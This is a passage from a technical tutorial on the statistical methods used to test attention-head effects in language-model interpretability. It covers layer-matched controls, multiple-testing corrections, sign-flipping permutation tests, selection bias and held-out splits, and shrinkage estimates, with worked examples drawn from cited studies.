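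The two tests can give different results for the same head. In Mazaheri's attention data, head 15 of layer 39 attended more to the passage when the question required knowing its language. The increase was 0.155, with an interval of 0.149 to 0.160, which excludes zero. But six of the 72 heads in the comparison layers had a larger increase. That gives a p-value of (6 + 1)/(72 + 1), or about 0.10, so by the usual standard head 15 does not differ significantly from the controls.

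The disagreement can also go the other way. A head can have zero effect and still be unusual, if all the others in its layer have an effect of 0.05 nats. Ranks also don't measure the size of an effect. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, named two attention heads in advance, and they ranked first and second of the 32 in their layer. There are 496 possible pairs, so the p-value is 1/496, or 0.002, and it would be the same if all 32 effects were a thousand times smaller.

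The comparison null is the right one to test when the claim is that a head is one of the main ones, but the zero null is usually right when the claim is that a head makes a small real contribution, because a small contributor may well be typical of its layer.

### Building matched controls

A fair comparison needs controls that resemble the tested components in everything except the property of interest. For a set of heads, the usual procedure is to

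1. replace each head in the set with a randomly drawn head from the same layer, leaving out the tested heads and drawing no head twice;
2. ablate the drawn set in the same way, on the same prompts and with the same output measure;
3. repeat this with new draws;
4. count the draws with an effect at least as large as the tested set's, add one, and divide by the number of draws plus one.

Matching the layer matters because heads in one layer read the same residual stream and have the same number of later layers to influence. On Huang's prompts, random heads from the same layers as the top five heads had nearly twice the average effect of random heads from the whole model.

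In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) used layer-matched sets to check a method for finding heads responsible for social bias. The models had to say which of two groups was, for example, more trustworthy, and an answer counted as unfair if it picked a group and fair if it declined to. One tested set in Qwen-2.5-7B contained ten heads that scored highly on fair answers but not on unfair ones. Ablating these heads changed eight of 80 answers from fair to unfair and none the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability that all eight changes went the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or 0.008.

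The controls weaken that result. Alam drew ten random layer-matched sets and excluded one because it left most of the answers unusable. With the other nine, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100%, compared with 76% for the intact model. The share for the tested set was only 0.37 standard deviations above the control average. Five of the nine random sets also had significant effects after correction for multiple tests, three towards unfair answers and two towards fair ones. One of them eliminated every refusal the model had given.

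Alam nevertheless argues that removing the tested set reliably destroys refusals, partly because removing the corresponding set in Llama-3.1-8B changed 13 answers in the same direction, an effect outside the range of its controls. The argument seems reasonable for Llama. For Qwen, the p-value of 0.008 shows that removing these ten heads has an effect, but removing ten others from the same layers often has as large an effect.

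Ten random draws can reveal a problem like this, but a test at the 5% level needs at least 19, because the smallest possible p-value with ten is 1/11. A single random control, which is common, could have given any result in Alam's range. If draws that break the model are excluded, the same rule has to apply to the tested set. Alam's rule excluded one of the Llama sets that the method had selected. That set had appeared to reduce bias but had mostly made the answers unusable.

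A control can also match the size of the disturbance. After patching in a donor's activation, Mazaheri removed the residual-stream direction representing the donor's language, which lowered the rate of donor answers by 11 to 19 percentage points. Removing a random direction, scaled to remove the same amount of activation, changed the rate by at most 1.3 points.

Patching experiments also need a control for the donor. Quirke patched activations from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, which raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209 nats. A control donor with the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338 nats. The patch clearly has an effect, but there is no reason to think it transfers addition.

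### When the controls include the large heads

Because effects are so skewed, a few heads with large effects in the control pool can prevent a set of heads with smaller effects from reaching statistical significance. Suppose we test five heads in GPT-2 small with an average effect of 0.05 nats, more than three times that of a typical head outside Huang's top five. If the controls come from all the other heads, about 17% of the random sets will contain at least one of the top five. A set with one such head averages about 0.09 nats, so the p-value can't fall much below 0.17, no matter how many prompts we use.

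Matching by layer can make this worse. Three of Huang's top five heads are in the first layer, which has 12 heads. If the tested set is two weaker heads from that layer, a random pair from the other ten has a 53% chance of including at least one of those three.

Comparing a head's effect with the mean of the others doesn't help either. In the 24-head layer from the previous section, the head with an effect of 0.03 nats barely exceeds the mean of the other 23, which is 0.027 nats because one of them has an effect of 0.40 nats.

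Heads with large effects can legitimately be removed from the control pool if earlier work or separate data identified them, but the test then compares the tested heads only with the remaining background. It is not legitimate to remove heads because they had the largest estimates in the same data. Suppose all 24 heads in a layer have the same true effect. If the experimenter removes the head with the largest estimate as an outlier, the next one ranks first of the remaining 23, with a p-value of 0.043. Removing that one too gives the next a p-value of 0.045, and if this continued, four ordinary heads in a row would reach 5%.

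### A thousand tests at 5%

If an experimenter tests at the 5% level 1,000 components that have no effect, 50 will be significant on average. About 25 of those will appear to support the behaviour and 25 to work against it. The tests are normally correlated when all components share the same prompts. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of significant results, but it makes the actual number vary more.

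The 50 false positives can outnumber the real findings. If 20 of the 1,000 components have real effects and the test detects 80% of them, the list will contain about 16 real effects and 49 false ones.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 components, each needs a p-value below 0.00005. A given null component then passes with probability at most 0.00005, and the probability that at least one passes, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 1,000 times that, or 5%. This bound holds however the tests are correlated.

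Correcting for 1,000 tests reduces power, because an estimate must be 4.06 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. Detecting an effect of 0.02 nats with a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore takes about 2,400 prompts, up from 784 when testing a single component.

Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction, which Alam used, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next smallest with 0.05/999 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It controls the same error rate as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.

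### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Someone who is drawing up a list of candidates may not mind a few false ones, as long as they make up a small share of it. The expected share of false positives among the reported findings is called the false discovery rate, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure aims to keep it below a chosen level $q$. With $m$ tests, one

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
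2. compares the value at rank $k$ with $qk/m$;
3. finds the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold;
4. reports everything up to that rank.

Here is an example with five heads and $q$ = 0.05.

| Head | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
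| C | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, heads A to D would be significant. Bonferroni and Holm keep only A. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps A, B and C, because C is the last head that meets its threshold. It keeps B even though B misses its own threshold.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. Under arbitrary correlation, one has to divide $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 7.5 for $m = 1{,}000$ tests, though few people do this.

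The significance threshold depends on what else is in the family, which is a problem for small effects. Mazaheri's object-tracking experiment corrected over 42 components, which included whole residual streams and attention blocks as well as 24 heads. If ten of the larger components have p-values near zero, the next component passes with a p-value of up to $0.05 \times 11/42$, or 0.013. In a family of just the 24 heads, the head with the smallest p-value could need 0.002 or less. So the obvious effects make it easier for doubtful ones to pass, and the doubtful ones account for most of the errors. If a list of 20 findings contains one false positive on average, and ten of the findings are beyond doubt, the error rate among the other ten is 10%. This may partly explain why the heads that entered and left the list of findings as Mazaheri changed the donors were mostly ones with small effects.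 Correcting heads and larger components separately is safer.

Choices in the analysis also count as tests, and they are easier to overlook. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) named four heads in Gemma 4 31B that mattered most under ablation, and all four ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a measure of text copying. The probability of this by chance is 0.0013, but the p-value rose to 0.013 when the permutation test allowed for picking the best of three measures and three cutoffs. The four heads also exclude a fifth that ablation had picked, which ranked 114th on copying. With it included, the probability that at least four of the five heads would rank in the top 38 by chance is 0.006 before any allowance for the choice of measure and cutoff. A similar tenfold increase would put that above 0.05.

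### The largest effect under the null

The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for correlation between components. If 1,000 components always give identical results, there is only one test, and dividing the significance threshold by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times stricter than necessary. A permutation test on the maximum accounts for the correlation by estimating how large the largest effect in the experiment would be if no component had a real effect. Any component whose effect exceeds the 95th percentile of this maximum is significant, with a family-wise error rate of 5%.

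When comparing two groups of inputs, researchers can shuffle the group labels to generate a null distribution. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) did this to find where a model represents demographic identity, recording the highest score among 1,089 locations after each shuffle. Patching a head involves no group labels, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly flipped the signs of the patching effects in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave models a few descriptions paired with words, such as "dried grape" and "raisin", followed by a new description. They then corrupted part of the prompt, restored one head at a time, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the right word.

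A sign-flipping test of this kind works as follows.

1. Put the effects in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each head, and average each column.
2. Toss a coin for each row. On tails, reverse the sign of every effect in that row.
3. Average the columns again and record the largest average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.

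Flipping the signs of a whole row at once preserves the correlations between heads. Xu and colleagues used 5,000 repetitions, as did *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which found 29 significant heads in Gemma 2 2B across two tasks. That many repetitions is enough to estimate a single percentile, but a Bonferroni correction over the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B would require p-values below 0.00001, and a sign-flipping test needs at least about 100,000 repetitions to produce one that small.

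A sign-flip test should flip the signs of independent units. *Readable, Faithful, Used* patched between 12 pairs of personas, with 20 questions per pair, and flipped the signs of whole pairs. This gives only $2^{12}$, or 4,096, possible sign patterns, which is few enough to list them all.

If the test uses plain averages, large heads raise the threshold for small ones. Take a head with an average effect of 0.41 nats and a standard deviation of 0.31 over 100 prompts, like Huang's strongest. Flipping its signs at random gives averages with a standard deviation of

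$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41^2 + 0.31^2}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

This head alone raises the threshold to about 0.085 nats, so a head with an effect of 0.03 nats would fail even if its standard error were 0.004. Dividing each average by its own standard error before taking the maximum puts the heads on a common scale. One can also remove the heads that pass and repeat the test on the rest, which still controls the family-wise error rate.

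### What sign-flipping assumes

Sign-flipping treats positive and negative signs as interchangeable, which they are if the effects are symmetric around zero, so that +0.3 is as likely as −0.3. An average effect of zero doesn't guarantee this, because a skewed distribution can also average zero. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applied sign-flipping to the effect of hiding words from a model, gives the usual but incorrect justification that a zero average is enough.

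Suppose a head adds 0.1 nats on 90% of prompts and subtracts 0.9 nats on the other 10%, so its average effect is zero. A sample of 20 prompts has a 12% chance of including none of the harmful ones. All 20 effects are then +0.1. Only one sign pattern in about a million gives an average that high, so the head appears highly significant. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore has a false-positive rate of 12%.

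With 100 prompts, the false positive rate drops to about 6%, but correcting for many components moves the threshold far into the tail, where the approximation is much worse. At the Bonferroni level for 1,000 tests, a head like this passes about 0.8% of the time instead of the intended 0.005%. A thousand such heads would produce about eight false positives, although the correction is supposed to keep the chance of even one below 5%.

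Skew in the other direction makes the test too strict. Sign-flipping will tend to miss the contribution of a head that hurts performance slightly on most prompts but improves it a lot on a few.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* justifies the test differently, noting that flipping an effect's sign is equivalent to swapping the two conditions being compared. That would be valid if the conditions were interchangeable under the null. But a model gives the same output every time it runs on the same prompt, apart from rounding, so if an intervention did nothing on any prompt, every effect would be zero and no test would be necessary. Researchers want to know whether the average effect is zero when individual effects are not, and for that the test requires the effects to be distributed symmetrically around their average. A histogram of the effects for each reported head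 is a quick way to check this.

A bootstrap version does not assume symmetry. It subtracts each head's average from that head's effects, resamples the prompts, and records the largest ratio of average to standard error across heads. However, no method can correct for a kind of prompt missing from the sample, so rare large effects remain a problem with 20 prompts.

### A threshold that was too high

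Aamir and Bin Adil scanned every attention head in eight models to test whether a head's activations reveal that the model is about to give up a correct answer. This measures decodability (what one can read from a head) rather than the head's causal effect, but causal studies often use the same thresholds.

Each head was scored by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen conversation where the model gave in ranks above one where it didn't. Chance is 0.5. To pass, the best head had to reach an AUROC of 0.70 and exceed two thresholds computed from 200 shuffles of the labels. The first was that head's average AUROC under shuffling plus two standard deviations. The second was the 95th percentile of the highest AUROC among all heads in each shuffle.

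In Qwen2.5-7B, 150 of the 784 heads had individual thresholds above the family-wise threshold of 0.821. Individual thresholds should be lower, because the maximum over all heads is at least as high as any one head's score on every shuffle. Twelve heads beat the family-wise threshold. The best of them scored 0.840 but failed because its individual threshold was 0.924.

Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to heavy tails. They say the shuffled scores of many heads were too spread out for a mean and standard deviation to describe them well. In a normal distribution, about 2% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the best head's shuffled scores averaged about 0.5, their standard deviation was about 0.21, and a normal distribution would put 5% of them above 0.85. But at most 5% can have been above 0.821, because otherwise the family-wise threshold would have been higher.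 Much of the spread must therefore come from other scores, such as those far below 0.5, which are irrelevant to whether 0.840 is unusually high.

They had committed to the rule in advance, so they kept the failure as their main result and reported the family-wise test alongside it. They recommend dropping the individual threshold for scans of this size. Anyone who still wants one can use an empirical percentile of the head's own shuffled scores, which can never exceed the same percentile of the maximum.

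Even a correct threshold only rules out chance. In the same model, 57% of the heads in the first layer exceeded their individual thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third. The model has barely begun to process the text in the first layer, so Aamir and Bin Adil suspect that these results reflect differences in the wording of the objections. Comparing layers reveals this possible problem, which shuffling the labels can't detect.

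### When almost everything passes

In Mazaheri's attention data, a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% does not separate the heads in the control layers from the rest. Of the 96 heads, 94 passed, including at least 70 of the 72 in the control layers.

With so many findings, the correction barely lowers the significance threshold, which at rank 94 is $0.05 \times 94/96$, or 0.049. A stricter method would have made little difference for a head like head 15, though. The interval around its shift of 0.155 implies a standard error of about 0.003, so the shift is roughly 50 standard errors from zero. With that precision, a shift of 0.006 would be significant on its own, and one of 0.012 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction over 1,000 heads.

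Almost any change in the prompt alters the residual stream slightly, so a head's average response is unlikely to be exactly zero. The smallest effect a test can detect shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. As $n$ grows, the share of significant heads therefore tends towards 100% and reflects the size of the dataset more than the heads. It is then more useful to test whether an effect exceeds the smallest one that would matter, or to return to the comparison null, under which head 15 ranked seventh out of 73.

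## Choosing components on some data and measuring them on other data

A head can pass a strict significance test and still have a much smaller effect than estimated. Researchers usually report the heads with the largest estimates, and those estimates are too large on average because overestimated heads are more likely to reach the top of the list. This selection bias, also called the winner's curse, can account for all of a small estimated effect, though it hardly matters for a head with a very large effect.

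### Why the largest estimate is too large

The estimate for head $c$ is its true effect plus an error, $\bar{e}_c = \mu_c + \varepsilon_c$. Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has any effect and that every estimate has a standard error of 0.02 nats. Each head's estimate then averages zero over repeated experiments, but the largest of the 144 averages more than zero. If the errors are independent and normal, the chance that all of them lie below $z$ standard errors is $\Phi(z)^{144}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that any one of them does. This reaches 50% at $z = 2.59$, and the average of the largest is slightly higher, at about 2.64. The largest estimate therefore averages 2.64 × 0.02, or about 0.05 nats, although the true effect is zero. The five largest estimates would average about 0.043 nats.

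The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Heads compared, none with any effect | Average of the largest estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 |
| 24 | 0.039 |
| 144 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 |
| 5,120 | 0.074 |

Heads measured on the same prompts share some error, and this shared error doesn't affect which head is selected. If the errors of any two heads have correlation $r$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 0.053 to 0.037.

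Large gaps between the heads' true effects also reduce the bias. A head whose effect is ten standard errors above the next one's is selected regardless of the noise, so selection doesn't inflate its estimate. The bias is worst when effects are so similar that noise determines their order, as most small effects are.

### Measuring the chosen heads on new prompts

The standard remedy is to choose heads on one set of prompts, the discovery set, and to measure the chosen heads on another, the held-out set. Let $\hat{c}$ be the head with the largest discovery estimate. Its held-out estimate is $\mu_{\hat{c}} + \varepsilon'_{\hat{c}}$, and the new error $\varepsilon'$ comes from prompts that had no influence on the choice. Whichever head won, its new error still averages zero:

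$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{e}'_{\hat{c}} \mid \hat{c}\big] = \mu_{\hat{c}} + \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon'_{\hat{c}}\big] = \mu_{\hat{c}}$$

In the example, the winning head's held-out estimate averages zero, which is the correct value. An ordinary confidence interval is also valid, and if five heads are tested on the held-out data, the correction for multiple testing only has to cover five tests, not 144.

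Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. If 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.02 nats, the 100 in the held-out half give 0.028, and getting back to 0.02 takes twice as many prompts overall. Selection also becomes less reliable. Suppose one head has a true effect of 0.06 nats and the other 143 have none. That head has the largest estimate a little under two thirds of the time with all 200 prompts, but only about a third of the time with 100. The rest of the time, a head with no effect is selected, and the held-out half gives an unbiased estimate for that head instead.

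Splitting the data does little harm in many interpretability experiments, because a program generates the prompts and can generate more. Held-out measurements also take little compute. Ablating each of 144 heads on 100 discovery prompts takes 14,400 runs, while ablating each of the best five on 2,000 new prompts takes 10,000, plus 2,000 baseline runs. The two sets don't need to be the same size. Splitting hurts more when the prompts come from a fixed pool, as with Aamir and Bin Adil's 568 trivia questions.

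A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate only while its results don't influence any choices. If a researcher dislikes the held-out result, changes the output measure and tries again, the held-out prompts have become part of the discovery set. Keeping the best of ten such attempts would reintroduce a bias of up to about 1.5 standard errors, though less in practice because the attempts would give similar results.

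### Cross-fitting and repeated splits

Cross-fitting uses each half of the data for both purposes. The experimenter

1. chooses a head on half A and measures it on half B;
2. chooses a head on half B and measures it on half A;
3. averages the two measurements.

Each measurement is unbiased, so their average is too. If selection yields the same head on both halves, the result equals that head's average effect over all the prompts. But selection may yield different heads, and the result is then the average of their effects, which describes the selection procedure more than any component. A report should therefore state which head was selected on each half.

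Reporting averages for only the heads that both halves chose brings the bias back in full, because a head in both lists was probably overestimated in both halves. The size of these heads' effects has to be measured on a third set of prompts. Agreement between the lists is still good evidence that some of the effects are real. If none of the 144 heads had an effect and the errors were independent, two top-five lists would share only 0.17 heads on average.

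The result from a single split also depends on which prompts landed in which half. Repeating the split many times and averaging the results removes this dependence and shows how often each head is chosen. But the repetitions reuse the same prompts, so a hundred splits don't give a hundred independent results, and dividing the standard error by ten would be wrong.

Méloux and colleagues also measured how stable a selection is, by searching for a circuit again in each of 100 bootstrap resamples. This doesn't correct the estimated effect sizes. The resamples contain the same prompts as the original data, so a head whose effect was overestimated by chance tends to be overestimated in the resamples too, and even a head with no effect can be chosen repeatedly. However, each resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, and these can serve as a held-out set for the heads chosen on that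 resample.

### Splitting by question or template

The proof that held-out estimates are unbiased requires the errors in the two sets to be independent. Suppose a dataset has two wordings of every question, and a random split puts one in each half. If a head's effects on two wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.8, its errors in the two halves have a correlation of 0.8 as well, because both halves contain the same questions. With normal errors of equal size,

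$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon'_{\hat{c}}\big] = 0.8 \; \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_{\hat{c}}\big]$$

so 80% of the selection bias survives. With 144 heads, no real effects and a standard error of 0.02 in each half, the winner would still have a "held-out" effect of 0.042 nats. Assigning whole questions to one half or the other avoids this.

The same reasoning applies to templates, the fixed sentences into which a program inserts names or numbers. If the conclusion is supposed to hold for other wordings, some templates should appear only in the held-out set. There are rarely more than a few templates, so it makes sense to hold out each in turn and report the results separately. Méloux and colleagues have some evidence on how much the wording matters. Circuits they found with paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.799, compared with 0.561 for circuits found with bootstrap resamples.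 But they didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, so the two averages cover different tasks.

### When the plain estimate has the lower error

An unbiased estimate isn't always closer to the truth. The table below shows the typical error (root mean squared error), assuming that errors are independent and normal and that using all the prompts gives a standard error of 0.02 nats for each head.

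| Situation | Plain estimate from all prompts | Half held out | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 heads, neither with any effect | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| 144 heads, none with any effect | 0.053 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| One head far ahead of the others | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

With two equal heads, the plain estimate is biased by 0.011 but has a smaller typical error than the held-out estimate, which uses half as much data. The plain estimate loses this advantage with six or more equal heads, and with 144 its error is almost twice that of the held-out estimate. If one head has a much larger effect than the others, there is no bias to remove, and holding out half of the prompts only adds noise.

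Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated this trade-off for A/B tests, which compare versions of a web page or message on different groups of people. They mostly compared two options with 20 to 100 people in total, and repeated each setting 20,000 times. When the options were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the plain estimate was the best choice for every purpose. For differences in between, cross-fitting still reduced bias well, but the plain estimate or a shrinkage estimate often had lower squared error.

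They also matched a simulation to data from a commercial testing platform, with two to ten options, 82% of which had no effect. With few options, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage had the lowest squared error, but bootstrap corrections overtook it as the number of options grew. A head scan has far more candidates and tests them all on the same prompts, so the methods may not rank in exactly the same order. The calculation for 144 heads suggests that the case for separate data is stronger for a head scan.

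In Berman and colleagues' simulations, cross-fitted intervals contained the true value too rarely when the options were equal and the samples small. When both halves favour the same option, both measurements tend to be too high, and when the halves disagree, both tend to be too low. These errors cancel on average, but they are positively correlated. The usual formula for the standard error treats them as independent, so its result is too small.

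Which method is best also depends on the question. Berman and colleagues distinguish the error about the chosen option, the error about the best option, and regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. The three are related by

$$\big(\bar{e}_{\hat{c}} - \mu_{\hat{c}}\big) - \big(\bar{e}_{\hat{c}} - \mu_{\text{best}}\big) = \mu_{\text{best}} - \mu_{\hat{c}}$$

The first term matters when reporting the effect of a particular head. For a researcher who only wants a good head for the next experiment, the regret on the right matters, and they should choose using all the data because this minimised regret at every effect size in the simulations.

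Some methods try to correct the bias without holding out data. A bootstrap correction resamples the data, picks a winner each time, and subtracts the average amount by which the winners were overestimated. The ordinary bootstrap fails when options are tied, and the modified versions in the simulations depended heavily on a setting the user must choose. Conditional inference calculates the distribution of the winner's estimate given that it won, but its intervals can become infinitely long when two options are close. Holding out data is simpler for a program that can generate another thousand prompts.

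### Five heads chosen on 100 prompts

Huang fixed the split into two sets of 100 prompts before measuring any head. The five heads with the largest discovery effects were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. On the held-out prompts they had these effects:

| Heads | Average held-out effect (nats) | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% bootstrap interval) |
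| Random sets of five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Random sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

None of the 1,000 random draws or 1,000 layer-matched draws reached 0.412, so both p-values are 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. The random draws came from about 481 million possible sets of five heads, so the exact p-value for that comparison could be far lower. Only 10,164 layer-matched sets are possible, so Huang could have checked them all.

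The comparison with random heads would have been uninformative without the split. The top five heads beat every other set of five on the discovery prompts by definition, so the p-value there would have been 0.001 (ties aside) even if no head had any effect. Five heads with no effect could have ranked anywhere among the random sets on the held-out prompts.

Splitting the data probably changed the estimated effect size very little. If no head had an effect and each had a standard error of 0.03 nats, the top five would average about 0.065 on the discovery prompts, a small fraction of 0.412. Repeating the experiment with 500 prompts again gave p-values of 0.001 against both kinds of control. In DistilGPT2, the five heads chosen in the same way had a held-out effect of 0.586 nats (interval 0.511 to 0.661), compared with 0.080 for random heads and 0.054 for layer-matched ones. Huang used only one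 split in each experiment, so we don't know how much the five chosen heads would change with another. The evidence that the effect is specific to copying is weaker.

These results concern the largest heads. For the small ones, the most informative number is the rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves, which the formula for the rank correlation converts into a typical change of rank:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1 - 0.974)(144^2 - 1)}{6}} \approx 9.5$$

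A head typically moved nine or ten places out of 144 between the two halves of the data. A head that ranked 40th in one half was very unlikely to be among the weakest in the other, but it could easily have ranked 30th or 50th. Heads at the very top have less room to move, so those in the middle probably moved further than average. The effects of the middle heads are the closest to zero and to one another.

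The rank correlation of 0.974 also doesn't show which of the small effects are positive, because it depends only on the order of the effects. Adding 0.05 nats to every effect would leave the correlation unchanged, but many heads that appear to work against copying would then appear to support it. To determine the sign of a head's effect, we need a held-out estimate and standard error for that head.

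*ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by how strongly they attend to the relevant value in the prompt, then ablated only the top 32, one at a time, on a separate set of prompts. The experimenters chose eight of these by the lower end of each head's bootstrap interval, taking at most two per layer. They then compared the eight with matched heads on another 256 prompts, where ablating the chosen heads did much more damage. Ranking by the lower end of the interval is a sensible way to avoid choosing heads whose estimates are high by chance, since an estimate of 0.10 ± 0.08 then ranks below one of 0.06 ± 0.02. But the design is better suited to finding strong heads than small contributors, because the first ranking would have excluded any head that contributes a little without attending strongly to the value.

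### A confirmation split with 55 unseen instances

Mazaheri was able to construct a split afterwards, without having planned one. Mazaheri chose layer 39 by screening 26 components on 20 instances (each a passage with its table of symbols), then chose head 15 by testing individual heads on 25 instances, and kept both choices fixed from then on. Later experiments used larger samples that included those 25 instances, so Mazaheri could compare them with the 55 that had played no part in the selection.

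| Effect (as a change in the rate of the donor's answer) | 25 selection instances | 55 unseen instances |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the residual stream at layer 39 | 0.400 (0.200 to 0.600) | 0.364 (0.236 to 0.491) |
| Part lost on removing the language direction, layer 39 | 0.120 (0.000 to 0.280) | 0.218 (0.109 to 0.327) |
| Part lost on removing the language direction, layer 42 | 0.080 (0.000 to 0.200) | 0.127 (0.055 to 0.218) |

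The first effect fell slightly, as expected after selection, and the second rose from 0.120 to 0.218, but neither change means much. Judging by the intervals, the rise of 0.098 has a standard error of about 0.09, so sampling error could easily explain it. Mazaheri also ran the direction-removal test only after choosing the layer, so its result was less likely to be inflated on the selection instances.

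The table is better evidence that the effects exist than that they grew. The intervals for removing the direction reach zero on the 25 selection instances but exclude it on the 55 unseen ones. Mazaheri also checked that the order of the instances, which determined the split, had no clear relationship with passage length, language or position in the source dataset.

Mazaheri states several limits. One secondary result was no longer significant on the unseen instances. The test that chose head 15 can't be split, because its 25 instances are the selection pool. The split also can't show that layer 39 was the right choice, since another screen might have chosen another layer. On the object-tracking task, layers 39 and 48 share the effect of attention. A confirmation split tests only the chosen component, not those the screen passed over, and a screen with 20 instances will miss most small effects.

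### Estimating the spread of the true effects

Two halves of the data can also answer a question about all the heads together, namely how much their true effects differ. Let head $c$ have the estimates $\mu_c + \varepsilon_c$ in one half and $\mu_c + \varepsilon'_c$ in the other. Taking the covariance across heads gives four terms:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mu + \varepsilon,\; \mu + \varepsilon') = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathrm{Cov}(\mu, \varepsilon') + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \mu) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \varepsilon')$$

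The last three terms average zero because the errors are unrelated to the true effects and to the errors in the other half. This leaves $\tau^2$, the variance of the true effects. Noise spreads out the estimates within each half, but it doesn't make the same heads come out high in both. The result holds even when heads within a half share some of their error, as long as the two halves are independent.

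The covariance between estimates from the two halves of the data can show that small effects exist before any one of them is detectable. Suppose the true effects of 144 heads are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, and the full dataset measures each with a standard error of 0.01. A head with an effect of 0.01 is then only one standard error from zero, too close to distinguish it from a head with no effect. But if the effects are normally distributed and the errors are independent, the covariance is nearly four standard errors above zero. That is strong evidence that the heads' effects differ, though it doesn't show which heads are responsible.

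The variance also determines how far to trust each estimate. If the true effects have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and an estimate has standard error $s$, the best linear guess at a head's true effect is

$$\tilde{\mu}_c = m + B\,(\bar{e}_c - m), \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

This is called shrinkage, and the factor $B$ is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from true differences. It is close to 1 when the measurements are precise and close to 0 when they are mostly noise. Here $s$ is the standard error for the full dataset, because the estimate being shrunk uses all the prompts.

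Suppose the true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The shrinkage factor is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0004), or 0.2, so an estimate of 0.05 becomes 0.01. If the true effects are normally distributed, this also removes the selection bias, because the shrunken estimate is the average true effect of all heads with that measured value, whatever their rank.

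The factor is an estimate too. In this example, the covariance has a standard error of about 0.000075 around a true value of 0.0001, so the estimated factor could easily be between 0.06 and 0.3. It would be negative in about one experiment in ten, and one would then set it to zero. More prompts or more heads make it more precise. Few interpretability studies seem to shrink their estimates, though Méloux and colleagues suggest shrinkage as a way to make circuits more stable.

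### What one large head does to the shrinkage

The calculation treats all heads as members of one population with a single spread, which is a poor description of a few large effects among many small ones. Suppose one of the 144 heads has an effect of 0.40 nats. On its own it adds about $0.40^2/144$, or 0.0011, to the variance of the true effects, which was 0.0001 without it. The factor rises to

$$\frac{0.0012}{0.0012 + 0.0004} = 0.75$$

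An estimate of 0.05 now shrinks only to 0.038, although nothing about that head or its neighbours has changed and its expected true effect is still about 0.01. The large head's estimate, which is 20 standard errors from zero and needs no correction, shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30. Berman and colleagues mention this excessive shrinkage of the large estimate as a limitation of the method when one option is far better than the others. For anyone studying small contributions, it is more serious that the small estimates shrink too little.

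Leaving out the large head and computing the factor from the remaining 143 solves the problem here, because a head at 0.40 is clearly different from the others. It would be harder to decide whether to leave out a head at 0.08.

### Mixture priors

A mixture prior makes that decision gradual. It models the true effects as draws from several distributions, some narrow and some wide, with the share of heads in each estimated from the data. Suppose 143 in 144 heads come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats and 1 in 144 from one with a standard deviation of 0.40. For each head's estimate, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the head came from each distribution. The final value is the average of the two shrunken estimates, one for each distribution, weighted by these probabilities.

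| Estimate (nats) | One factor for all heads | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| 0.08 | 0.061 | 0.028 |
| 0.10 | 0.076 | 0.091 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The mixture shrinks the estimate of 0.05 as if the large head did not exist, and it leaves the large head's estimate unchanged. Between those two estimates, the more likely group changes over a small range. An estimate of 0.08 probably comes from a small head whose effect was overestimated by chance, while one of 0.10 probably comes from a head in the wide group.

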